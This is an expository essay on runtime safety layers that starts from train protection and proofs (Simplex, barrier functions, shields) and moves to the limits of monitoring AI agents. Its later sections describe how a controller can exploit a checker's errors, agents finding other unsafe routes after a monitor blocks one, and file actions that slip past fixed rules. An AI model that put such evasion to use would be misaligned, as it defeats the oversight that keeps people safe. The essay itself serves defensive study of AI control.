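Engineers can guard against mistakes in a program by adding a second, different program. The Austrian interlocking system Elektra does this with a checker called the safety bag. The main program works out how to carry out the signaller's requests, such as setting a route. The safety bag checks the main program's commands against if-then safety rules before the trackside equipment carries them out. A typical rule would forbid moving a set of points while a train is standing on them. The developers planned a prototype with roughly 100 to 200 rules, written in a language for what was then called artificial intelligence, but people wrote the rules by hand and the checker did not learn.

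Elektra also triplicates its active hardware so that it keeps running when a component fails. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, report that the first installation entered service in 1989 and that about 15 were in operation six years later. Even if all 15 had run since 1989 without a dangerous failure, they would have accumulated only 90 years of operation, enough to show a rate below about one dangerous failure in 30 years per installation. Railways need a far lower rate, so the case for the safety bag rests mostly on its design.

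The safety bag's rules, like the braking calculation in ATC-NS, do not depend on how the controller reached its decision, so they could also check a learned program. But the safety bag will approve a dangerous command if no rule forbids it, or if a track circuit wrongly shows a section as clear.

### Do different programs fail independently?

In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs to the same specification, and the programs' outputs are compared or put to a vote. Some engineers have hoped to multiply the programs' failure rates, as railways do for a driver and a train stop.

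Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Every test produced 241 yes-or-no results, and any difference from the results of a thoroughly tested reference program counted as a failure.

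Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected from their separate failure rates.

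About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Several checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

Voting still reduced failures. According to Knight and Leveson's figures in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a single program failed on average on about 70 inputs in 100,000, and three programs voting together failed on about four. That is roughly a 17-fold improvement, but it would have been several hundred-fold if the programs had failed independently.

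Knight and Leveson were replying mainly to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the technique, and his former students. These critics blamed the result on casual programming, too little testing and a small problem, and said that their own experiments had come out differently. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiments had never tested for independence, and that where UCLA had published failure rates, its programs were less reliable than theirs. A NASA group had also reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, using 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to UCLA's. The problem was small, as the critics said, but the UCLA program they compared it with had only 1,288 lines. Knight and Leveson's reply seems convincing, especially since they claimed only that independence had failed for the program they tested.

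Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several programs make the same error at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result has failed too. That is true in flight, but a train can stop when its programs disagree, so Joseph's objection carries more weight on a railway. However, Knight and Leveson also reported that voting on each of the 241 results separately made no difference. Whether to apply the emergency brake is a yes-or-no question, so any two programs that get it wrong will give the same wrong answer.

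Programs written by people working separately can fail on the same input because some inputs are harder than others. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else, each program fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs then fail together on one input in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

Bishop adds that the structure of the task can also make versions fail together. When a program combines several conditions with "or", an error in one condition affects the result only if all the others are false. The inputs that make them false are the same in every version, so even unrelated mistakes show up together. The missile problem is full of such combinations, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case. But he notes that taking the minimum of several values has the same effect, and a train's speed limit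 is the minimum of several curves. If two programs contain unrelated mistakes in the curve for points, both will tend to go wrong as the train approaches points.

Later experiments with stricter development had better results. In one flight control experiment, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults after the second round of acceptance tests. Bishop concludes that different programs deserve the most confidence when each is already likely to be correct. Testing also cannot settle how far to trust them. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

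Cost used to limit N-version programming, but language models have made extra versions cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. Versions from the same model may well share more mistakes than versions written by students 3,000 miles apart.

All versions of a program written from the same specification share its mistakes. Bishop reviews a German experiment on reactor shutdown in which the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. He therefore prefers to give the second system a different function where possible. Where that isn't possible and the requirements are well established, as in railway interlocking, he considers different programs worthwhile.

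The two units of ATC-NS fit this advice fairly well, since the emergency unit has a simpler job and a different program. The emergency unit never chooses a brake step, so a programmer's misunderstanding of how to choose one is unlikely to cause the same mistake in its program. But both programs depend on the same idea of what makes a train safe, and if that idea omits a danger, neither unit will brake for it.

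## What can be proved about an override that ignores how the controller works

If the electronics, data and brakes of a system like ATC-NS all work, one can prove in a few lines that the train will stop in time, no matter who or what is driving.

### The train case

Let *d* be the distance to the point the train must not pass, *v* its speed, and *b* the deceleration its brakes are certain to reach. The train needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop. If it braked fully from now on, the distance left over would be

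*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*

The safe set contains every combination of distance and speed for which *h* is at least zero. The protection layer does not intervene while *h* is positive and brakes fully when *h* reaches zero.

While the train runs with acceleration *a*, which is negative when it brakes, *h* changes at the rate

−*v*(1 + *a*/*b*)

Under full braking, *a* is −*b* or a stronger deceleration, so the bracket is zero or negative and *h* cannot fall. Before then, the controller may accelerate, coast or change its command ten times a second. But *h* varies continuously, so it must reach zero before it can become negative, and at zero the brakes come on and keep it from falling further. Since *h* never becomes negative, *d* never drops below *v*²/2*b*, which is never negative, so the train stops at the point or short of it.

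This argument does not depend on how the controller works. The safe set is also as large as it can be, because if *h* is negative and the brakes deliver only *b*, the train will pass the point even under full braking, and no other action would stop it sooner.

Platzer and Quesel proved both results in *European Train Control System* (2009), using KeYmaera, a program for constructing and checking proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion. They modelled a version of ETCS, the European standard for train protection, in which a radio centre assigns each train a stretch of track. Their model allowed the controller any acceleration between full braking and full power. They then showed that the model can reproduce every journey that a common type of automatic speed controller produces. A neural network that chooses brake and power settings also stays between full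 braking and full power, so the proof covers it too.

A layer that held every train at the platform would be safe but useless, so Platzer and Quesel also proved that a train can reach any point on the line, as long as the radio centre keeps extending its permission to move.

### Checking at intervals

A computer checks *h* only every Δ seconds, and the train may accelerate in between. If the controller applies full power just after a check, with acceleration *A*, the train will cover *v*Δ + *A*Δ²/2 metres before the next check and reach a speed of *v* + *A*Δ. The layer can leave the controller in charge for another interval only if

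*d* ≥ *v*Δ + *A*Δ²/2 + (*v* + *A*Δ)²/2*b*

If the inequality holds, *h* will still be at least zero at the next check, whatever the controller does. Otherwise, the override must brake for the whole interval, which keeps *h* from falling. Either way, the train is still in the safe set at the next check, and the same reasoning applies again.

Compared with continuous checking, the train needs an extra distance of

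(1 + *A*/*b*)(*v*Δ + *A*Δ²/2)

A train travelling at 200 km/h needs 2,778 metres to stop at the deceleration used earlier, 0.556 m/s². A check once a second adds 86 metres, of which 56 are the distance the train covers at its present speed and 30 allow for the speed it might gain at a full-power acceleration of 0.3 m/s². A check every tenth of a second adds less than nine metres. Any delay in the brakes counts as part of Δ, because in the worst case the train keeps accelerating until they act.

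The official specification that Platzer and Quesel started from does not state this correction, so they had to work it out. Without it and a few similar conditions, their model of the specification allows collisions. In *CESAR*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) automated the search for such conditions. They gave their program a model of a train with blanks in place of the rules for when the train may accelerate or brake. The program filled in the blanks on the assumption that the controller would cause an overrun whenever the rules allowed one. It filled in essentially the inequality above for accelerating and "true" for braking, meaning that the train may always brake.

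If the layer receives the requested acceleration in advance and can hold the controller to it for the whole interval, it can use that value instead of *A*. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a train controller that forecasts its stopping point this way, by assuming one more cycle at the current acceleration and then braking.

### What the proof assumes

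The proof applies only if the layer has the train's true position and speed, or a limit on the error in each. If the position may be off by up to eight metres, the layer can subtract eight metres from *d*.

The brakes must reach *b* every time, not just on average. Platzer and Quesel extended their proof to cover wind, friction and other disturbances that change the acceleration by a limited amount. If a disturbance can weaken the braking by up to 0.1 m/s², the train from the example needs about 3,390 metres to stop instead of 2,778. Symbolaris' *Case Study* lists later proofs for American freight trains, which account for slopes, bends and the time brake pressure takes to travel along the train. These more detailed models leave fewer effects for the safety margin to cover, but they still depend on correct input values.

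The brake must also work. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so a backup designed for the intact system may not work for the damaged one.

Platzer and Quesel's theorem assumes that the radio centre never moves a train's stopping point closer to the train. An emergency message makes the train brake immediately, but the theorem still guarantees only that it will stop before the existing stopping point, not that it will stop short of a nearer landslide.

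Finally, the train must be safe once it has stopped. Its brakes have to hold it on a slope, and the signalling has to keep other trains away. A car that stops in a motorway lane also meets the mathematical condition, but another car may hit it from behind.

All these premises have to hold whatever the controller does. On a long descent, a controller could drag the brakes until they overheat, which would reduce the real deceleration below *b*. The proof covers anything the controller does inside the safe set, but only if nothing it does there can weaken the brakes.

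### Simplex: a verified backup takes over

Full braking is a very simple backup controller. The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues, allows any backup that engineers can verify. Sha introduces the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items. It then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The combination always sorts correctly, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

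One can check whether the backup could still rescue a physical system after a command, even though one often cannot tell whether the command is correct. A state is recoverable if the backup could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. At each check, a decision module lets the main controller's action through only if the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. Otherwise the backup takes over. Phan et al. (2019), who use a neural network as the main controller, call an action that fails this test unrecoverable.

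The proof works as it did for the train. The system starts in a recoverable state, every action that passes the test leads to another recoverable state, and the backup keeps the system in recoverable states once it takes over. For a train, the backup is full braking, the recoverable states are the safe set, and the decision module applies the inequality for periodic checks.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a simpler secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should fly only in states from which the secondary controller could keep it stable. These states are much harder to work out than a train's braking distance, because the secondary controller has to keep the aircraft flying rather than stop it.

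To use Simplex, engineers need a verified backup and a model of how the system moves under the backup's control, and they must calculate the states from which the backup can recover. They also have to verify that faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the backup or the decision module, and that the backup always runs on time. A main controller that can overwrite the backup's memory or use up its processor time invalidates the proof, even if it never requests a dangerous movement.

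Most of the computation happens in advance. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculated a path-following robot's recoverable states before it started. During operation, its decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands.

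Finding all the recoverable states is difficult, so engineers usually settle for a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid, that they can prove contains only recoverable states. This is safe, but the backup then takes over in many situations where the main controller could have carried on. Jäger and colleagues reduce these unnecessary takeovers by using several backups. For instance, a car that is too close to an obstacle to brake may still be able to steer around it, so a decision module with both backups can wait longer before intervening. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) instead designs the backup itself to have a large safe region and to bring the system back within a deadline.

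### Control barrier functions: the smallest correction

Switching from one controller to another can be abrupt. With a control barrier function, the layer instead changes the controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider systems whose state *x* changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

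Here *u* is the command, such as a motor force, and *f* and *g* describe the physics. The engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) that is at least zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. This function is a control barrier function if, in every state considered, some available command satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The system may therefore approach the edge quickly while it is far away but must slow its approach as it gets closer. At the edge itself, *h* may not fall at all. Ames and colleagues state the central theorem: any sufficiently smooth controller that always satisfies the condition keeps the system in the safe set, provided *h* is not flat at the edge. Some earlier methods did not let *h* fall anywhere, which made them needlessly strict.

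To enforce the condition, the layer takes the command *k*(*x*) that the controller requests and finds the *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *k*(*x*)‖²

among the commands that satisfy the condition. If the requested command already does, it goes through unchanged.

For the train, *h* can again be the spare distance *d* − *v*²/2*b*. With *α*(*h*) = *γh*, where *γ* is a constant the engineers choose, the condition becomes

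*a* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

The layer passes on the requested acceleration or this limit, whichever is lower. The table gives the limit for a train at 200 km/h, with the same *b* as before and *γ* = 0.1 per second.

| Spare distance | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.44 m/s² |
| 556 m | 0 (no further acceleration) |
| 278 m | −0.28 m/s² (half braking) |
| 0 m | −0.56 m/s² (full braking) |

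The brakes come on gradually, but earlier than the braking curve requires, so the trip takes longer. A larger *γ* delays the braking and makes it more sudden.

Much of the work is in finding *h*. For a train, the distance *d* itself does not work, because it shrinks at the rate *v*, which the brakes cannot change instantly. Close to the stopping point, a fast train therefore has no command that satisfies the condition. For such cases, Ames and colleagues propose picking an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and letting *h* be the smallest distance that would ever remain if the system carried out that manoeuvre from now on. With full braking, a train's *h* is exactly *d* − *v*²/2*b*, so the barrier function and the Simplex backup lead to the same safe set.

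Few systems have such a convenient formula. Engineers can simulate the manoeuvre from each state, but they also need to know how *h* changes in every direction, and the computation becomes demanding as the number of variables grows. They can instead use optimisation to search for a suitable polynomial, but the resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary.

Once the layer has *h*, it has to solve a small optimisation problem in every control cycle. Jäger and colleagues, who prefer Simplex, object that this problem becomes much harder, and its worst-case running time difficult to limit, if the motion does not depend on the command in the simple way assumed above. Several safety conditions may also conflict and leave no permitted command. Near the edge, small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. These objections matter little for a train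 with one command and a brake that always satisfies the condition, but they are more serious for a car that has to steer and brake around several other vehicles.

Another advantage, according to Ames and colleagues, is that the condition drives a system back into the safe set if noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. This is not guaranteed for a train, because once *h* is negative, the formula requires a deceleration greater than *b*, which the brakes may not be able to provide.

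### Shields: a game solved in advance

A shield protects a system that engineers have modelled with a finite number of states. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat safety as a game between the system and its environment. At each step the environment can make any move the model allows, and the system replies with an action. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. A program finds every state from which the system can win whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that lead to one of these states.

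A small model of a train on a track of cells illustrates the calculation. At each step the controller raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged, and the train then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. The train loses if it moves past the last free cell.

The program starts with all the states in which the train has not yet lost and repeatedly removes those from which it cannot avoid losing. At speed 2 with no free cells, the train loses even if it slows to 1, so the program removes this state. In the next round it removes speed 3 with two free cells, because braking leads to the state it has just removed and any other action loses at once. It stops when a round removes nothing. A train at speed *s* then needs at least *s*(*s* − 1)/2 free cells, which is a braking curve in whole numbers. At speed 3 with six free cells, the shield lets the train brake or hold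 its speed but not accelerate.

In a fuller game, the environment would also move, for example by making the next stretch of rail slippery. A state would then remain only if the train had a safe response to every such move.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank with a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to two litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The complete game has 602 states.

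The shield can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the controller chooses it. In the second case, the controller may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. The shield must then stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation as long as the environment behaves as modelled. They also prove that it blocks an action only if a violation could follow in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far. The shield needs an exact specification and a model that covers all relevant behaviour of the environment, but it doesn't need a detailed simulation. For the tank, the model needs only the range of possible flows, not why the flow changes.

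If the environment does something the model excludes, the system wins the game. This makes sense in a proof, since nobody can promise safety once the assumptions fail. But a shield that applied this rule literally would permit every action from then on. A railway would treat the same observation as a fault and stop the train.

The main difficulty is the number of states. Ten kilometres of track divided into ten-metre cells, with 285 possible speeds, gives 285,000 states, which a computer can handle easily. With a second train that moves independently, the number rises to about 81 billion. Engineers therefore have to leave out every detail that does not affect safety, and they have to justify each omission.

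The program solves the game once, and after that the shield only looks up the permitted actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that solves the game before training begins and generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world. It can generate the model because the simulation's rules are already available as code. For a real railway or road, someone has to write the rules and check that they are true.

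### When the controller can change without a new proof

In all three methods, the safety argument depends on the set of permitted actions, not on the controller that chooses among them. A railway could therefore change how its trains are driven to save energy without proving again that they obey the speed limit. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, call the set of permitted actions a control envelope and prove that a largest one exists for every game they can express in their logic.

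This is especially useful for learned controllers, which developers retrain often. They must still test whether a new version does its job well, but a version that makes poor suggestions need not make the system less safe, because the layer will intervene more often.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when this promise holds. It allows for the worst possible controller, which can see the true state of the system and the layer's errors and exploits them. Every action must pass through the layer, so the controller must have no other way to reach the motors or brakes. The controller must also be unable to avoid the check through what it reports. If the layer skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence, a controller that always reports high confidence is never checked.

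A common way of certifying actions fails even without a hostile controller. Suppose the layer tests each proposed action separately, perhaps with a simulation or a learned safety score, and wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time. Many learned systems propose several actions or try again after a rejection. If all the proposals are unsafe and the tests err independently, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is

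1 − 0.95^*k*

A 5% chance of error on one proposal does not guarantee a 5% chance overall for a controller that can keep trying. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The increase is smaller if the tests tend to err together, and there is none if they always do.

Wan and colleagues remedy this by certifying a whole set of actions before looking at any proposal. The layer can then allow an unsafe action only if the set contains one. If it does, the worst possible controller will choose it. The worst-case risk for that decision is therefore exactly the chance that the set contains an unsafe action, however many proposals the controller makes. The braking curve already works like this, because the layer calculates the permitted speed from the train's position and repeated proposals do not change it.

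The risks of separate decisions still add up. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of certifying an unsafe action and the layer makes ten checks a second, the bound on the risk of certifying at least one unsafe action reaches 3.6% after an hour. Wan and colleagues recommend calculating the permitted actions by a fixed rule, so that the only statistical risk comes from estimating the system's state. Engineers should then limit the chance that this estimate is ever wrong during the journey.

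The state is often uncertain because the layer cannot observe everything. Suppose a train asks to enter a section that may be clear or occupied. Let *p* be the chance that the layer permits this when the section is occupied, and *q* the chance that it refuses when the section is clear. Let *δ* measure how well the observations distinguish the two cases, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never look alike. Wan and colleagues prove that

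*p* + *q* + *δ* ≥ 1

If the two cases look identical to the layer and it is allowed to make the dangerous error at most 1% of the time, it must refuse at least 99% of the time when the section is clear. Even with *δ* = 0.9, it must refuse at least 9% of the time. No rule can do better, because the layer lacks the information to tell the two cases apart reliably.

Railways work around the limit in the ways the theorem allows. ATC-NS permits only speeds that are safe wherever in its section the train ahead may be. If no action is safe in every case consistent with the observations, the layer has to use its backup, and the train brakes. No calculation on the following train can reveal that rust has made an occupied section look clear, so the railway prevents this by keeping the rails clean.

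On a road or in a warehouse, the layer often has to rely on cameras and learned perception. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models. They note that perception errors inevitably carry over into the scene description that later checks depend on.

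Wan and colleagues' theorem assumes a list of safe actions in each state and a reliable backup, although producing them is most of the work in the three methods above. It also applies only when all commands pass through a single layer. If separate layers check a car's steering and its brakes, engineers have to redo part of the analysis.

The estimate of the system's state must also be reliable under every controller, and retraining can most easily invalidate the safety argument here. Suppose engineers measure a distance sensor's errors while the present controller is driving. A retrained controller may take bends faster or follow other vehicles more closely, so the sensor will face different scenes and may make larger errors. Even on a railway, a controller that brakes harder makes the wheels slide more often, which adds to the error in the train's estimated position. If the engineers' error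 limit does not allow for these larger errors, they need a new safety argument, even though the protection layer is unchanged.

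## What an override cannot enforce

The braking curve enforces the rule that a train must never pass a certain point. Simplex, control barrier functions and shields also enforce rules about what must never happen. But a railway also wants its trains to arrive, and a company wants its software to keep secrets. An override cannot enforce either requirement in the same way, even if its sensors are perfect and every command goes through it.

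### Safety and liveness

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers a monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it if the next step would break a rule. The monitor observes only the current run, so it cannot work out what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way.

Such a monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule meets three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Any violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Nothing the program could do later may undo the violation, because the monitor will already have halted the program. Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property.

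"The train never passes a signal at danger" is a safety property. Schneider's software example is another: a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor for this rule needs only one bit of memory. It permits everything until the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program on any attempt to send.

A liveness property instead requires something to happen eventually, such as the train reaching Osaka or a server answering every request. However badly a run begins, it can still continue in a way that satisfies the rule. A train that has stood at Nagoya for ten hours has not broken it, because it may still leave. A monitor enforcing this rule therefore never has a reason to halt the train, and halting it would only ensure that it never arrives. Platzer and Quesel proved that their protection layer allows a train to reach any point on the line, but a driver can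 still refuse to move.

Many requirements have one part that a monitor can enforce and another that it cannot. In Schneider's example of a seller and a customer, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering once the customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver, since the seller can simply do nothing.

Adding a deadline, as in "The train reaches Osaka by noon," makes the requirement a safety property, because any violation is definite at noon. The monitor still cannot enforce it, since halting the train does not halt the clock. Schneider makes the same point about computers. A monitor cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, but it can enforce a limit on the number of program steps, because halting the program also stops the steps.

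Braking distance raises a similar problem, because a monitor can halt a program at once but not a train. The protection layer therefore enforces a stricter rule, that the train must never leave the safe set. Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the original, but may block harmless runs. In the extreme case, the stricter rule forbids everything. For a train, it blocks few harmless runs because engineers can calculate the braking distance.

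### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study what they call edit automata, monitors that can hold back a program's actions, release them later and insert actions of their own.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) illustrates the difference between two kinds of monitor with the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor that must allow or block each action as it comes cannot enforce this rule without blocking legitimate payments. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks the runs in which a confirmation would have followed. An edit automaton reports to the program that the payment has gone through, but holds it back until the program issues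 the confirmation, then releases both. If the program never confirms, the payment never goes out. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

Ligatti and colleagues require a good monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but not transparent.

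Edit automata can meet both requirements for every safety property and for some liveness properties. Apart from an unusual exception, they can enforce a rule only if an endless run obeys it exactly when the run keeps returning to points at which everything so far is in order. This condition excludes some ordinary rules, such as the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. Suppose the program always opens the next file before closing the last. It may eventually close every file, but some file is always open. An automaton that waits until all the files are closed would hold back the program's actions forever.

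The method also works only if the program can carry on as though the action had taken effect. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot hold back an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. The same is true of a train's movement. A railway can withhold permission to move, as a signal at danger does, but it cannot delay three kilometres of travel while the controller carries on as though the train had covered them.

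### Rules about many runs

Some rules apply to a whole set of runs rather than to each run separately. If a railway requires an average delay of under a minute, whether one train may arrive five minutes late depends on the delays of all the others. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such a rule a hyperproperty and gives average response time as an example, though its main examples concern secrecy.

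*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that arranges meetings. Its user lets it share which calendar slots are free, but not why the others are busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free, but the busy one holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free, so neither message looks wrong, but someone who noticed the pattern could learn about the interview from the offer.

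Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect a breach of this kind if it checks runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm. An assistant that always offers slot 10 reveals nothing, but one of its runs can look exactly like the first run above. An alarm on that run would be false, so the monitor has to let it pass. The same applies to every other run, and a more sophisticated monitor would not help because no single run contains the evidence.

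The company can accept false alarms, or it can compare runs. Comparison becomes harder if the assistant chooses partly at random, because two offers may then differ by chance. The company would need many runs and would still have only statistical evidence. It can also prevent the breach by having the assistant write its offers from a copy of the calendar without the reasons. This seems the best solution where possible, though the assistant then cannot use the reasons for anything helpful either.

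The argument that a new controller needs no new proof as long as it stays within the permitted actions also fails for secrecy. In Clarkson and Schneider's counterexample, a program may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it meets their secrecy requirement. A new version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the old one could have done, but it reveals the secret every time.

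### Judging a program before it runs

Examining a program before it runs, instead of watching it, cannot in general determine whether it would do harm. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies this result to advanced AI and argues that no general procedure could guarantee containment, even if people could write down perfect control strategies.

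*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can certify the program. A gatekeeper that could judge every such program correctly could also settle every such conjecture.

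A time limit makes the question answerable, but not quickly. If programs may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one for an hour in isolation and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker finishes well within the hour, the program has time to do this, which makes the prediction wrong.

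A monitor can often avoid this problem because it does not have to predict anything. It lets the program run and blocks the command to open the safe if the program issues it. Similarly, ATC does not predict whether the driver will brake. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) compare the approaches in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* and find that a monitor with access to the program's text can enforce strictly more rules than a check made before the run.

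A check made beforehand can instead be conservative and refuse every program it cannot prove harmless. It will then refuse some harmless programs, such as the Goldbach program if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them. That is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for a learned controller that was rewarded in training for getting past the check.

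All this assumes that opening the safe is a single command that the monitor can recognise and block. Whether harm takes that form depends on the task.

### A train and an open-ended task

ATC needs a train's position and speed, and it can measure both to within known errors. A monitor for office software can read the name, size and owner of every file exactly, but the harm done by deleting a file depends on whether someone still needs it, which the file system does not record.

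The set of possible actions differs even more. Whoever drives a train can choose only an acceleration between full braking and full power. An AI agent with access to a command line can enter any text the computer accepts, including programs it just wrote. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of sending covers every way to send one, and some may be hard to find. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents find other unsafe routes after a monitor blocks the direct one.

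The protection layer also has to predict an action's effects. For a train, this takes one formula and a few measured values. No such formula exists for office work, where the effects of a command depend on other programs and on what people do next. Monitors for agents therefore mostly check only the next action or the next few. According to the same survey, these monitors are the most practical method available, but their guarantees cover only the near future.

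A train can brake whenever there is doubt, and once it has stopped it is usually safe. An agent can stop far more quickly, but stopping does not undo what it has already done, such as sending emails. If it stops halfway through moving a database, the company may be left with two incomplete copies and no working one.

Finally, someone has to write down what the layer must prevent. For a train, that means points it must not pass and speeds it must not exceed. For office work, the list is much longer and less certain to be complete. *Tether* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents, uses a policy of 24 rules with numerous exemptions and lists of permitted items, and calls writing such policies tedious and error-prone. It also has a computer-checked proof that no sequence of permitted actions breaks seven stated conditions. Such a proof catches rules that don't do what their writers intended,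 but not dangers the writers never thought of. ATC's track database has a similar weakness, since its entries can all agree and still be wrong.

### Tidying a company's files

Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy a shared drive with 200,000 files. The agent can read, write, move, rename and delete files, and it can send email. The company sets four fixed rules. The agent must never permanently delete a file, open the payroll folder, send a file outside the company or use the command that changes who may read a file. All four rules are safety properties that a monitor can check exactly.

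| What the agent does | Do the rules stop it? |
|---|---|
| Permanently deletes old invoices | Yes |
| Emails a contract to a supplier | Yes |
| Saves an old draft over the final version of a report | No, because overwriting is not the delete command |
| Moves a list of planned redundancies from a manager's private folder to a shared one | No, because the file takes on the new folder's permissions without any command to change them |
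| Renames a price list that the ordering system opens by name every night | No, because the rules permit renaming |
| Stops halfway and leaves the drive in two different filing systems | No, because finishing the job is a liveness property |

The company could close some of these gaps with better rules. A monitor can check whether moving a file would change who can read it, and it can treat overwriting as deletion. Protecting the price list is harder, because the company would need a complete list of the programs that open files by name, and few companies have one. No simple rule can identify the final version of a report when two versions both have sensible names.

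To do that, the monitor would need to judge the contents of files. Ray similarly distinguishes a spending limit, which a program can check exactly, from the question of whether an email contains personal data, which only a fallible judge can decide. That judge is usually another learned model, so the protection layer is no longer entirely fixed.

Stricter rules would quickly increase the number of harmless actions a person has to review. Suppose the job takes 20,000 moves and renames, of which 20 would do harm. If a person spends ten seconds approving each action, approval takes about 56 hours. Suppose instead that a learned judge flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. That produces 18 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the warnings are correct. A person who gets that many false warnings may start dismissing them out of habit, as drivers did with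 the cab alarm of 1966.

The monitor could also block every flagged action without asking anyone, but then the agent would finish less of its work. In one of Ray's tests, a strict monitor blocked 78% of an agent's calls. This cut the attack success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%, but also the task completion rate from 25% to 18%.

### Narrow rules on irreversible acts

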